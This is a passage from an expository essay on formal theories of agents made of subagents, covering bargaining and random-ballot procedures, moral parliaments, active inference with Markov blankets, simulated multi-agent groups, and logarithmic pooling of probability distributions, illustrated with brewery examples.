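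The theorem also has exceptions. If Bob's value can only be \$1 or \$4 and Alice's only \$0 or \$3, with equal odds, a fixed price of \$2 produces every worthwhile sale. The theorem also assumes that utility is linear in money, and Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, find that two parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk. Myerson and Satterthwaite note an earlier result that honesty and efficiency are compatible if members can't refuse to take part. This condition may be easier to meet inside a mind than between firms, because a person's drives can't leave the person, while firms can usually walk away from a deal. The drives would still need something to pay each other with.

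### The moral parliament

Ngo takes his voting rule from work on moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when you don't know which moral theory is right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely you think it is, and said the metaphor seemed roughly right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) made the proposal more definite. The delegates first bargain, and may trade votes on one motion for votes on another or propose new options. Each delegate then casts one vote, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

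In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a theory on which only human welfare counts, which favours the pie. She has 30% in one that counts pigs but not clams, which favours the linguine, and 10% in one that counts all animals, which favours the curry. The other 20% is in a rule against eating pork, which allows the linguine or the curry. She would choose the pie if she followed her most likely theory, and the linguine if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, because most delegates strongly object to the pie, a few strongly object to the clams, and nobody strongly objects to the curry. They admit that the example doesn't contain enough detail to prove this.

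The number of delegates a theory gets doesn't depend on how high it says the stakes are, so doubling all of its utilities has no effect. A majority also can't ignore the other delegates, because every vote they cast for an option it hates gives that option some chance of winning.

Alice and Bob's choice of beer shows the effect of the bargaining. Each has half the votes. The table lists Alice's expected utility first and Bob's second.

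| | Bob votes for lager | Bob votes for brown ale |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice votes for stout** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.85, 0.35 |
| **Alice votes for brown ale** | 0.35, 0.85 | 0.7, 0.7 |

If both switch to brown ale, each gets 0.7 instead of 0.5. But however Bob votes, Alice gains 0.15 by voting for stout, and he has the same incentive to vote for lager. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the partners reach 0.7 only if they can bind themselves to the deal. Under the random ballot, members vote honestly when they can't make binding deals and reach an efficient outcome when they can, as we should expect from Gibbard's theorem.

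Ngo likes the way such deals build on one another to produce coalitions made of coalitions. Suppose four members have a quarter of the votes each, and each values their own ideal at 1 and the others' ideals at 0. Each expects 0.25. If two of them agree on a compromise worth 0.7 to both and nothing to the others, each expects 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If the other two do the same, the two blocs have half the votes each, and both would accept a general compromise worth 0.5 to everyone.

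Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament can find compromises that don't maximise any weighted sum of the theories' values. This seems doubtful for their preferred voting rule. If brown ale were worth only 0.45 to each partner, it wouldn't maximise any weighted sum, but delegates who maximise expected value wouldn't choose it either, because the lottery is worth 0.5 to them. The parliament's real advantage is that it needs no common scale for comparing the members' utilities.

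### Extreme demands

Ngo concedes that the random ballot rewards threats once members can bargain. Suppose Alice and Bob can adjust the brown ale's recipe, with one gaining exactly what the other loses, and they split the gain from any deal equally. Honest voting would give each 0.5, and the deal would raise both to 0.7.

Now suppose Alice falsely says that her favourite is a smoked beer, which is worth 0.9 to her and −1 to Bob. If the talks fail and she votes for it, she expects 0.45 and Bob expects 0. A deal is still worth 1.4 in total, so they split a gain of 0.95 equally. Alice ends up with 0.925 and Bob with 0.475, which is less than he would get if nobody bargained. If Bob answers with an equally nasty beer of his own, the deal goes back to 0.7 each, but now both expect −0.05 if the talks fail. Appel's ROSE solution aims to remove the reward for threats like this, but it takes the players'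 values as given, so it doesn't address Alice's lie about hers.

Majority voting in the parliament can also produce cycles. Suppose three members with equal votes rank three options A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical problem. If the parliament takes decisions one at a time, it may make a series of choices that every member likes less than another available series. If it takes all its decisions together, the members can avoid this by trading concessions, but the single decision is then too complicated for anyone to make.

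A random ballot also has a small chance of picking something almost everyone opposes. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates bargain and vote as though a lottery will decide, when the option with the most votes actually wins. They can stipulate that the delegates never find out, but subagents that learn from experience would eventually notice that small minorities never win, and large blocs would then stop making concessions. Ngo's version keeps the lottery.

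### Bargaining over procedures

Ngo's broader proposal is that members who can't verify each other's honesty should agree on an incentive-compatible procedure instead of a shared utility function. His best-known example is "I cut, you choose". Suppose a cake is half chocolate and half vanilla. Alice values the chocolate half at 0.8 and the vanilla half at 0.2, while Bob values each at 0.5. Alice cuts the cake into two pieces that she values equally, with five-eighths of the chocolate in one and everything else in the other. Bob takes the second piece, which he values at 0.69, and Alice gets 0.5. The procedure guarantees each of them at least half the cake by their own measure, whatever the other does.

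But if Alice knows Bob's tastes, she can do better by cutting between the flavours and leaving a sliver of chocolate on the vanilla. Bob takes the vanilla piece, and she gets almost 0.8. If she has misjudged him and he takes the chocolate, she is left with about 0.2. The procedure protects both sides, but it is not fully incentive-compatible, because the chooser always does best by following his true preferences while the cutter may not.

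The other simple procedures on Ngo's list include giving each subagent sole control over one type of decision, picking a subagent at random for each decision, voting between two options, and letting one subagent choose another to delegate to. These closely resemble the rules Gibbard found, in which one member decides or only two options can win.

Members can agree on such procedures without foreseeing every decision they will face. Suppose decisions about beer and about labels come up equally often. Getting her way is worth 3 to Alice on a beer and 1 on a label, and the reverse is true for Bob. If they draw a ballot each time, each expects 1 per decision. If Alice takes charge of the beer and Bob takes charge of the labels, each expects 1.5, and neither has to report any preferences afterwards. Ngo suggests that the members could choose among procedures by an idealised bargaining rule such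 as Nash's. However, they must then say how much each type of decision matters to them, so they have an incentive to lie when choosing the procedure rather than when making each decision. Bob, for example, could pretend to care deeply about beer to get something in return for giving it up.

Ngo compares four things that a group might turn itself into:

| Form of the merged agent | Advantages | Disadvantages |
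|---|---|---|
| A complete policy, fixed in advance | Pareto optimal | Doesn't cover new problems |
| An expected utility maximiser | Obeys the axioms | Inflexible, and members may have no way to build it |
| A decision procedure | Flexible, and members can build it from themselves | Members can game it, and its behaviour is hard to predict |
| An incentive-compatible decision procedure | Flexible, buildable, and stable when members act strategically | Hard to design and to predict |

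The last row omits that an honest procedure will often have to forgo results that every member would prefer. This follows from the theorems of Gibbard and of Myerson and Satterthwaite. Ngo accepts some inefficiency in exchange for trust, but how much a group should accept depends on how well its members can check each other's claims.

### The hypothesis

Another drawback of a decision procedure is that its members have beliefs and goals but the procedure itself doesn't, so a group that merely takes turns would not count as a superagent. Ngo's answer, the *coalitional agency hypothesis*, is that expected utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would in many cases arrive at something like a prediction market for beliefs, auctions for actions and votes for values. We could then call the market's prices the group's beliefs and the results of the votes its goals. Ngo also reaches this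 design by starting with active inference, a theory in which goals are predictions that an agent makes true by acting, and changing it to withstand conflict among the agent's parts.

A random ballot suits this design because it gives each outcome a probability, and the group can judge a plan by how closely its likely results match those probabilities. Ngo also points out that, because its result is a lottery, a random ballot escapes Arrow's impossibility theorem, which limits how individual rankings can be combined into a single group ranking. Gibbard's theorem still applies to random ballots.

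Judging plans by their distance from a vote has odd results. If Alice and Bob split the vote equally between stout and lager, a fair coin toss between them matches the vote exactly, so the group prefers the toss to either beer, which violates the independence axiom. Garrabrant would welcome that violation. The result for brown ale is harder to defend. Both partners value it at 0.7, but if they fail to agree on it before the vote, it gets no votes, and a plan to brew it counts as a poor match.

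The design can also go against a preference that all its members share, as averaging their beliefs and tastes did at the fair. Both partners preferred plan 1 (stout if it rains, lager if it's dry) to plan 2 (the reverse). Suppose the market's price for rain is 0.55, and Alice has 40% of the votes and Bob 60%, so the group's goal is 40% stout and 60% lager. At that price, plan 1 gives a 55% chance of stout and plan 2 gives a 45% chance. The group chooses plan 2 because it comes closer to the goal.

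Ngo's main evidence is Critch's theorem that members who disagree about the future should bet their influence on it. He takes this to suggest that bargaining over procedures leads to prediction markets. Critch's rule avoids the failure at the fair, but only by letting good forecasters gain influence over the group's *values*. To copy it, a coalition would have to let members buy votes with their market winnings, and the votes would then reflect members' forecasting records as well as their values. Critch also assumes that members know each other's beliefs and can commit to a complete policy, while Ngo's proposal is for members who can do neither.

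Several other steps have no proof. Ngo doesn't derive the market, the auctions or the votes from a bargaining rule, and he says he knows of little work on bargaining over procedures. He also doesn't show that mechanisms that work well separately still encourage honesty when combined. Suppose the brewery will serve stout if the market price of rain is above 60 cents, and the price is 55. An employee who thinks 55 is right but badly wants stout could buy shares until the price reaches 61. If this takes twenty shares, she overpays by at most \$1.20, which she may be willing to do to get stout. Ngo describes the work as vague and tentative, and has asked for mathematicians to help make it rigorous.

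Ngo also argues, according to a critic's summary of his remarks at a Carnegie Mellon University conference, that an agent needs subagents to be robust in hard domains, where it has to invent new concepts. That would be a reason for coalitions to exist even where no separate agents ever met to bargain, but it doesn't establish which procedure they would use.

One commenter on Ngo's proposal questioned whether the theory needs coalitions, since a single agent could choose to listen to other agents, or even to mere computations, and do what a coalition of them would endorse. Ngo replied that one could also describe a company as a set of individuals with separate contracts, but that this would make it hard to explain things like a political fight over the company's staff policy. The commenter answered that companies may be useful to study without being the definition of an agent, and that individual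 agents might already have whatever Ngo wants from coalitions.

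## Active inference at more than one level

Expected utility theory separates an agent's beliefs from its goals, and so does Ngo's coalition, which uses a market for beliefs and votes for goals. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience and Ngo's other starting point, treats a goal as a kind of prediction. Its supporters also claim that the same equations describe cells, organisms and groups, which, if true, would mean that a scale-free theory of agency already exists.

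The theory grew out of *predictive coding*, an account of perception in which the brain constantly predicts the signals from its senses. It mostly passes upwards only the *prediction error*, the difference between the prediction and the signal, whereas on an older view signals from the eye pass through successive layers of the brain, which extract more and more abstract features from them. The brain then revises its model of the world to shrink the error. Suppose a brewer expects a vat to be at 20°C and the thermometer reads 24°C. Her best estimate is 22°C if her expectation and the thermometer are equally precise, and 23°C if the thermometer is three times as precise.

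Active inference adds that an agent can reduce prediction error by acting. In the AXRP interview, Kulveit gives the example of someone who predicts that he will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds. His hand is empty, so he can either give up the prediction or pick up the cup and make it true. The brain might use the same machinery for both. It would revise the prediction by inferring what most likely caused its sensory signals, and it would act by inferring which muscle positions are most likely, given that he will be holding the cup. Kulveit thinks that predictive coding is now fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists, but that they still disagree about active inference.

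An agent that could revise every prediction would never need to act, or might only look for predictable surroundings, such as a dark room. The theory therefore gives agents some *fixed priors*, predictions that no evidence can change. If evolution has fixed the prediction that a person's body is warm, she can't get used to being cold and has to warm up. She then learns that she usually wears a coat in winter, and this prediction also works as a goal. Kulveit guesses that evolution had to fix only a few predictions, such as those about food and bodily safety, and that learning supplies the rest.

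The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that we should change our beliefs to fit the world, but change the world to fit our desires. He asked why someone who predicts a cup in his hand doesn't just look at a photograph of his hand holding one. Kulveit replied that a still picture wouldn't fit the rest of the person's model of the world, though a better illusion might. For example, if an experimenter hides a person's hand and strokes it in time with a visible rubber one, the person starts to treat the rubber hand as their own. Kulveit places the difference between perceiving and acting at the edge of the body. A muscle sends signals about how contracted it is, as a sense organ would, but if the brain predicts a contraction level of 0.75 and the muscle is at 0.6, the muscle contracts.

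If beliefs and goals share so much machinery, people should often confuse what they hope for with what they expect. Wishful thinking is common, but other theories can explain it too.

### Two kinds of free energy

An active inference agent has a *generative model* $p(o,s)$, which gives the probability of each observation $o$ together with each hidden state of the world $s$. Its current belief about the hidden state is $q(s)$. The *variational free energy* of that belief is

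$$F[q,o] = E_{q}\big[\ln q(s) - \ln p(o,s)\big] = D_{KL}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big] - \ln p(o)$$

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, $D_{KL}$, measures how far the belief is from $p(s \mid o)$, the belief that Bayes' rule would give. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The last term, $-\ln p(o)$, is the *surprise*, which is larger for observations that are less likely under the model. Either term alone is often too hard to compute, but the agent can compute their sum from the middle expression.

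Suppose Alice thinks there is a 20% chance that a vat has spoiled. A spoiled vat smells sour with probability 0.9 and a healthy one with probability 0.1, so the probability of a sour smell is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. If she smells something sour but keeps her belief at 20%, the divergence is 0.52 and the surprise is 1.35, for a free energy of 1.86 after rounding. If she revises her belief to 69%, as Bayes' rule requires, the divergence disappears and the free energy falls to 1.35. No belief about the vat can lower it further, so to reduce the surprise she has to change what she smells.

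To choose a plan $\pi$, the agent looks for the lowest *expected free energy*. Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025), in *As One and Many*, write it for whole sequences of states and observations. For a single step, it is

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{E\big[\ln q(s\mid o,\pi) - \ln q(s\mid \pi)\big]}_{\text{information gain}} - \underbrace{E\big[\ln p(o\mid C)\big]}_{\text{pragmatic value}}$$

Both averages are over the states and observations that the agent predicts if it follows the plan. The agent's belief about the state is $q(s \mid \pi)$ before it sees the result and $q(s \mid o,\pi)$ afterwards, so the *information gain* measures how much it expects to learn. The distribution $p(o \mid C)$ gives high probability to observations the agent prefers, so the *pragmatic value* is high when the plan is likely to produce them.

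If we set the information gain aside and write $U(o)$ for $\ln p(o \mid C)$, the agent picks the plan that maximises

$$\sum_o q(o\mid\pi)\,U(o)$$

which is its expected utility. We can also go the other way. Given any utility function over a finite set of observations, let each observation's preferred probability be $e^{U(o)}$ divided by the sum of these exponentials. Its logarithm is then $U(o)$ minus a constant, which affects no choice. Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2025), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, convert the payoffs of games into preferences this way.

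The information gain can change which option an agent chooses. Suppose a brewery is about to make its last batch ever, and its preferred distribution assigns a probability of 0.9 to a good batch and 0.1 to a bad one. Its usual yeast makes a good batch 70% of the time. A new yeast is equally likely to always work or never work.

| Yeast | Pragmatic value | Information gain | Expected free energy |
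|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | −0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| New | −1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

The brewery tries the new yeast, although this makes a bad batch more likely and the brewery will never use what it learns. An expected utility maximiser would take such a risk to get information only if the information could improve a later choice, unless it valued knowledge for its own sake.

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) presents the extra term as an advantage, because the theory then includes both expected utility and the design of informative experiments without a separate bonus for exploring. But the term also makes the scale of the utilities affect the agent's choices, whereas doubling all of a von Neumann–Morgenstern agent's utilities doesn't change its choices. If the preferred distribution is 0.99 and 0.01 instead, the gap between the utilities of a good and a bad batch roughly doubles,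 and the brewery goes back to its usual yeast, at 1.39 against 1.61.

### Blankets within blankets

To apply these formulas to a group, we need to know where the group ends and its environment begins. Active inference uses a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates a system statistically from its surroundings. If $\mu$ stands for the states inside, $\eta$ for those outside and $b$ for the blanket, then

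$$p(\mu,\eta\mid b) = p(\mu\mid b)\,p(\eta\mid b)$$

Once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside gives us no more information about the inside. The blanket consists of *sensory states*, which affect the inside without being affected by it, and *active states*, which affect the outside without being affected by it. A brewery's sensory states might be the orders it receives, and its active states the deliveries it makes. If the brewery has no other contact with its customers, interviewing them won't help someone who has seen every order and delivery to predict the staff's plans any better.

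The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have developed the *free energy principle*, the claim that we can describe any system that maintains a Markov blanket as minimising the variational free energy of its sensory states. A cell, an organ, a body or a group of people may have such a blanket. In a group, some members form the group's blanket and others its interior, and each member also has their own blanket.

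This comes close to what Kulveit wants from a formalism, since the objects at every level have the same type and have both beliefs and goals. It might even express a firm's wish for loyal employees. Although employees are inside the firm's Markov blanket, the firm could have a fixed prior about the results of its staff surveys, just as a body has fixed priors about its own temperature.

Kulveit also likes that the theory naturally allows a mind to have several competing models of the same sensory input. He is more hopeful about mathematics based on active inference than about the alternatives, though he doesn't claim that anyone has the right formalism yet. He compares the theory's present state to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when physicists were unsure which formulations were equivalent. He also suspects that trying to explain all living things with the theory may be too ambitious.

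The free energy principle doesn't specify how a group's beliefs and goals depend on its members'. The relation is simple if all the members have the same generative model. *A Variational Approach to Scripts* cites work showing that an organism's parts can form a target shape under this condition, and describes cultural groups whose free energy is lowest exactly when each member's is. But members with the same model, including the same preferences, have little to bargain about.

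*Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (2022) derives an exact link between levels for a specially designed kind of agent. Together, these agents perform a form of Bayesian inference by sampling. The link is "very fragile", and simple changes to the agents' models or to how they interact break it.

### Simulated groups

Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021), in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, simulated two agents looking for food on a ring of 60 cells. Neither agent knows its own position. Each has a chemical sensor that is more likely to fire near food, but one agent's sensor is very good and the other's very poor. Each agent has two targets, one of them shared with the other agent.

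The study varied two abilities. With *theory of mind*, the weak agent can use its partner's movements to work out its own position. With *goal alignment*, both agents drop their private targets. Kaufmann and colleagues ran each of the four combinations 180 times:

| Abilities | Weak agent | Group's free energy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Slow to find a target | High |
| Theory of mind only | Faster | No clear improvement |
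| Goal alignment only | Slower than with theory of mind only | Clearly lower |
| Both | Much better | Lowest |

The group results are less informative than they look. The group is a large collection of such pairs, each on its own ring, so most of its members never meet. Kaufmann and colleagues define the group's free energy to fall as agents get closer to the food the group expects them to reach, and they assign the shared targets themselves, so it is unsurprising that the group does better when its members drop their other targets. They also leave the group's actions undefined, so the group perceives but doesn't act. The more interesting finding is that a member can get better at pursuing its own goals without helping the group.

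Ruiz-Serra and colleagues studied members whose goals can conflict. Their agents play repeated games, and each agent tracks how likely the others are to cooperate without knowing the others' payoffs. In one of the games, the Stag Hunt, two hunters who cooperate catch a stag, worth 4 to each. If both hunt hare, each gets 2. If only one hunts hare, he gets 3 and the other gets 1.

When payoffs are converted into preferences, a player who is certain of receiving a payoff of $g$ has an expected free energy of about $4.44 - g$. The two players' total is 0.88 when both hunt stag and 4.88 when both hunt hare. But a player who expects the other to hunt hare would raise his own expected free energy from 2.44 to 3.44 by switching to stag, so both can get stuck hunting hare.

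Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ran 50 trials of each version for 1,000 rounds, starting with 500 rounds of Chicken. Most two-player groups ended up hunting stag, but some hunted hare. In three-player groups, everyone cooperated in every trial when any two players could catch the stag, but nobody cooperated in any trial when all three were needed. Playing the easier version first built enough trust to move groups towards cooperation in the harder one. This worked better than reducing the temptation to defect.

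The members' total expected free energy may therefore not be at its minimum even when each member tries to minimise its own. This doesn't refute the free energy principle, because the sum of the members' free energies needn't be the free energy of a group agent. A group stuck hunting hare might still fit some other group-level model. But it does mean we can't assume the group wants whatever would be best for its members taken together.

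### Reading a group's mind from its behaviour

Waade and colleagues tried to find the group-level model. They built groups that repeatedly choose among three slot machines, one of which produces the preferred outcome 80% of the time and the others 20%. One member passes the results to 4, 8, 16 or 100 *internal* members, who vote for a machine. Another member draws one vote at random and carries it out, as in the random ballot. They then treated each group as a single experimental subject and estimated its *action precision* from its choices. This number is higher the more reliably an agent takes the action it considers best.

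When all the internal members had the same precision, the group had that precision too. When they differed, the group's precision was close to their average, though it rose more slowly than the average did. Choosing the option with the most votes, instead of using the lottery, made the group much more precise than its members, especially when the group was large. For example, suppose each of 100 members picks the best of three machines half the time and each of the other two machines a quarter of the time. The group then chooses the best machine in 50% of rounds under the lottery, but in over 99% when the most votes win.

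When the members wanted different outcomes, the group's estimated precision fell sharply. But the method can't always distinguish disagreement from indecision. Suppose half the members want the usual outcome and always vote for the best machine, while the other half want the opposite outcome and always vote for one of the other two at random. The lottery again produces the best machine 50% of the time and each of the others 25% of the time, so from outside, the group looks the same as 100 members who agree on the outcome but are indecisive. Waade and colleagues acknowledge in general that their method can't separate models that produce the same behaviour.

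A group can look like an active inference agent even if its members are not active inference agents. In *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*, Heins (2026) simulated schools of 4 to 256 fish that prefer dark water. Each fish swims more slowly where it is darker and responds to its neighbours. No fish estimates which way the darkness lies, but the school can still find it. If the fish on the left is slower than the fish on the right, it is probably darker on the left. The speed of a third fish, not in line with the other two, is evidence of whether it is darker ahead or behind.

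Heins combined such differences into a belief for the whole school. The belief scored 0.97 for schools of 64 fish and 0.54 for schools of 256, on a scale where 1 means exactly the right direction and 0 means no relation to it. The schools of 256 spread over areas where the direction varies. Shuffling the speeds among nearby fish reduced the belief's accuracy to almost nothing. The belief was also overconfident in larger schools. At 128 fish, the squared errors of the local estimates averaged about three times what their uncertainty implied.

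### Whether the boundary is real

The fish don't need Heins's calculation to swim, so it is unclear whether the belief belongs to the school or only to Heins's description of it. Jelle Bruineberg, Krzysztof Dołęga and colleagues raised the same problem for Markov blankets in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a feature of the networks researchers draw to show which variables depend on which. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that a blanket in such a model doesn't show that the system has a real boundary in the same place. That conclusion requires further philosophical assumptions that aren't part of the mathematics.

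Waade and colleagues arranged their simulated agents into a blanket by hand and chose the form of the group's model. In the repeated games, only moves pass between players, so the moves form each player's blanket. If the players could also talk between rounds, their moves would no longer fully separate them. Every science has to choose its variables, and once they are chosen, it is a fact about the system whether some of them separate the others. But here the choice also determines which agents the theory finds.

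A Markov blanket may be necessary for agency, but it can't be sufficient, because almost anything may have one. A stone's outer layer, for example, can serve as a blanket for its core. If we know the full history of the layer's temperature, measuring the air outside won't help us predict the core's temperature. The core also tends towards the temperature of its surroundings, so we could call its temperature an estimate of the weather. But by Dennett's test the stone isn't an agent, because the physics of heat already predicts everything this description does, and more simply.

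Heins proposes a stricter test. Let $C$ be a fixed rule for reading a belief off the physical state $s$ of the school, $F_y$ the way the school moves when it receives input $y$, and $B_y$ the (approximately) Bayesian update for that input. The school carries out the inference if

$$C\big(F_y(s)\big) \approx B_y\big(C(s)\big)$$

Letting the fish move and then reading off the belief should give about the same result as reading off the belief and then updating it. A researcher who fixes $C$ and $B$ in advance can't adjust the description afterwards to fit whatever the fish do. Heins has not yet run this test, which first requires finding what in the school would store its memory of past evidence.

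### Goals that cannot bargain

Ngo objects that active inference can't yet describe strategic interactions between different goals inside one agent. Suppose one part of a brewer wants to make stout and another wants to make lager. The formula for expected free energy has a single preferred distribution, which might assign each beer a probability of 0.5. This mixes the two goals before the agent starts to plan, so the parts can't bluff, threaten each other or trade Monday's batch for Tuesday's. The competing models that Kulveit mentions don't fill this gap, because they compete to explain the same input, which a model can do without anticipating what the others will do.

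Recent work has only partly closed this gap. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues provide a clear framework for strategic interaction, which they say active inference lacked even for separate agents, but each of their players has only one set of payoffs. In Waade and colleagues' experiment with conflicting preferences, the conflict is inside a group agent, but its members vote without considering how the others will vote. Kaufmann and colleagues remove the conflict by having the agents drop their private targets. Rangarajan and Rao (2026), in *Hierarchical Active Inference Using Successor Representations*, use several levels to plan in large environments rather than to resolve conflicts between goals.

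The mathematics doesn't seem to rule out strategic players, like those in the Stag Hunt, sitting inside a group's blanket and jointly determining what the group does. Such an agent could get stuck with an outcome even when all of its parts prefer another available one. Kulveit has said he would like a theory to describe bad equilibria of this kind, such as self-sabotage in people.

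## Agents as probability distributions that are multiplied together

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, by Su Hyeong Lee, Risi Kondor and Ngo (ICML 2026), models an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and a group as a product of its members' distributions. Each subagent has its own distribution, instead of the agent's goals being mixed into one preferred distribution from the start. A member benefits from the group if the group's behaviour suits it better than its own would.

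Each distribution is a prediction, a goal and a way of acting. If Alice gives brown ale a probability of 0.7, she expects brown ale, likes it, and would brew it 70% of the time if she acted alone. Her utility for an outcome $o$ is $\log P_A(o)$, the natural logarithm of its probability. This is just below zero for an outcome she would nearly always choose and very negative for one she would hardly ever choose.

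### Averaging and multiplying

There are two standard ways to combine distributions. A *linear pool* averages them, and a *logarithmic pool* multiplies them and rescales the result:

$$P_{\text{lin}}(o) = \sum_i \beta_i P_i(o), \qquad P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

The weights $\beta_i$ add up to 1, and $Z$ is the sum of the products over all outcomes. The two pools differ most when someone is confident that an outcome won't happen. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.5. With equal weights, the linear pool gives it about 0.25 and the logarithmic pool about 0.03. In a logarithmic pool, any member can veto an outcome by giving it zero probability.

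A linear pool behaves like a random ballot, since we can sample from it by picking a member at random and then sampling from that member's distribution. A logarithmic pool favours outcomes that every member finds fairly likely. Suppose Alice and Bob predict sales with narrow bell curves of the same width, hers centred at about 100 barrels and his at about 200. The linear pool has two peaks, at 100 and 200, while the logarithmic pool is a single bell curve centred at 150. That may be a good compromise between two goals, but it is a strange forecast, because neither partner thought 150 was likely.

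Lee and colleagues show that each pool also minimises a weighted sum of divergences between the group and its members. For the logarithmic pool, the divergence is $D_{KL}(P\,\|\,P_i)$, which is large when the group often does things that a member would almost never do. For the linear pool, it is $D_{KL}(P_i\,\|\,P)$, which is large when the group almost never does things that a member would often do.

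Lee and colleagues also derive the logarithmic pool from Harsanyi's weighted sum. If the group's utility is $\sum_i \beta_i \log P_i(o)$, exponentiating and rescaling it gives the product above. Harsanyi's group always picks an outcome with the highest sum, while a group using the logarithmic pool only picks such an outcome most often.

### Pooling before or after learning

Logarithmic pools have an advantage when a group learns. Suppose Alice and Bob again give rain probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, and both then see the barometer fall, which is three times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. Bayes' rule triples each partner's odds, so Alice's forecast rises to 0.92 and Bob's to 0.56. The brewery could pool these new forecasts, or pool the old ones and update the result.

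| | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The order doesn't matter for the logarithmic pool because Bayes' rule is also a multiplication. If $L(o)$ is the probability of the evidence given $o$, each member multiplies $P_i(o)$ by $L(o)$ and rescales. Multiplying the members' results together gives

$$\prod_i \big(L(o)\,P_i(o)\big)^{\beta_i} = L(o)^{\sum_i \beta_i} \prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i} = L(o) \prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

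which is what the group gets if it pools first. The last step requires weights that add up to 1. If both partners had a weight of 1, the brewery would count the barometer twice.

Statisticians call this property *external Bayesianity*. *LLM-Prior* (2025) credits Genest and colleagues with proving that only logarithmic pools have it. According to *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015), that claim assumes that, apart from rescaling, the group's probability for an outcome depends only on the outcome and on the members' probabilities for it. A linear pool can also avoid the problem if its weights change with the evidence. Suppose the barometer falls before 60% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. Critch's rule then raises Alice's weight from 0.5 to 0.62, and the weighted average of the updated forecasts is 0.79, the same as if the brewery had averaged first and then updated.

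External Bayesianity applies only to evidence that every member has seen and interprets in the same way, as *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) points out. If Alice alone sees the barometer, her odds triple, but the pool's odds rise only by a factor of √3 ≈ 1.7. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) contrasts this property with Franz Dietrich and Christian List's requirement that one member's private evidence count in full, which leads to multiplying the members' distributions together, each with a weight of 1. So the right weights depend on whether the members' evidence overlaps, which no one can tell from their distributions alone.

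With two outcomes, a logarithmic pool averages the members' log-odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) interprets the result as the opinion of an imaginary expert whose evidence is as strong as the members' evidence on average, assuming they all started from the same prior. It then raises the question of why we should average evidence at all. In Mongin's urn example, the logarithmic pool of the two answers is 10%, the same as their average, even though the two answers together prove that the number of white balls is even.

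### When every member gains

Lee and colleagues measure what member $i$ gets out of a group by its *welfare gap*:

$$\Delta_i = E_P[\log P_i] - E_{P_i}[\log P_i]$$

The first term is the member's expected utility when the group's distribution determines the outcome, and the second is its expected utility when its own distribution does. The member gains if $\Delta_i$ is positive, and a group is *strictly unanimous* if every member gains.

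With only two outcomes, no group of members with different distributions is strictly unanimous. Let $x_i$ be the probability that member $i$ gives to stout, and $x$ the pool's probability. The welfare gap simplifies to

$$\Delta_i = (x - x_i)\,\log\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}$$

Since the pool averages the members' log-odds, $x$ lies strictly between the lowest $x_i$ and the highest. The logarithm is positive for a member who favours stout, so that member gains only if the pool gives stout a higher probability than the member does. If the member with the highest $x_i$ favours stout, that member therefore loses. If not, nobody favours stout, and the member with the lowest $x_i$ loses because the pool gives stout a higher probability than that member does.

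For example, if Alice gives stout a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.6, the pool gives it 0.79. Bob gains 0.08 and Alice loses 0.25. If Alice gives it 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.3, the pool gives it 0.57, and both lose.

Linear pools can't be strictly unanimous with any number of outcomes. An expectation under a linear pool is the weighted average of the expectations under the members' distributions. The weighted sum of the members' gains is therefore

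$$\sum_i \beta_i \Delta_i = \sum_{i,j} \beta_i\beta_j\big(E_{P_j}[\log P_i] - E_{P_j}[\log P_j]\big) = -\sum_{i,j}\beta_i\beta_j\, D_{KL}(P_j\,\|\,P_i)$$

If any two members differ, some of these divergences are positive, so the sum is below zero and at least one member loses.

A logarithmic pool with three outcomes can benefit everyone. Suppose Alice and Bob both mostly choose brown ale, but Alice sometimes chooses stout and Bob sometimes chooses lager. With equal weights, they pool as follows:

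| | Brown ale | Stout | Lager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.699 | 0.300 | 0.001 |
| Bob | 0.699 | 0.001 | 0.300 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.953 | 0.024 | 0.024 |

Before rescaling, brown ale gets 0.699 and each of the other two beers gets $\sqrt{0.300 \times 0.001} \approx 0.017$. The three values add up to 0.734, and dividing each by that sum gives the last row. Alice's expected utility is −0.618 under her own distribution and −0.533 under the pool, so she gains about 0.086, and so does Bob.

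Alice gains 0.215 because the group replaces most of her stout with brown ale, which she likes better. She loses 0.129 because it also replaces a little of her stout with lager. Under a linear pool, the group would brew brown ale 70% of the time and stout and lager 15% each, and both partners would lose 0.85.

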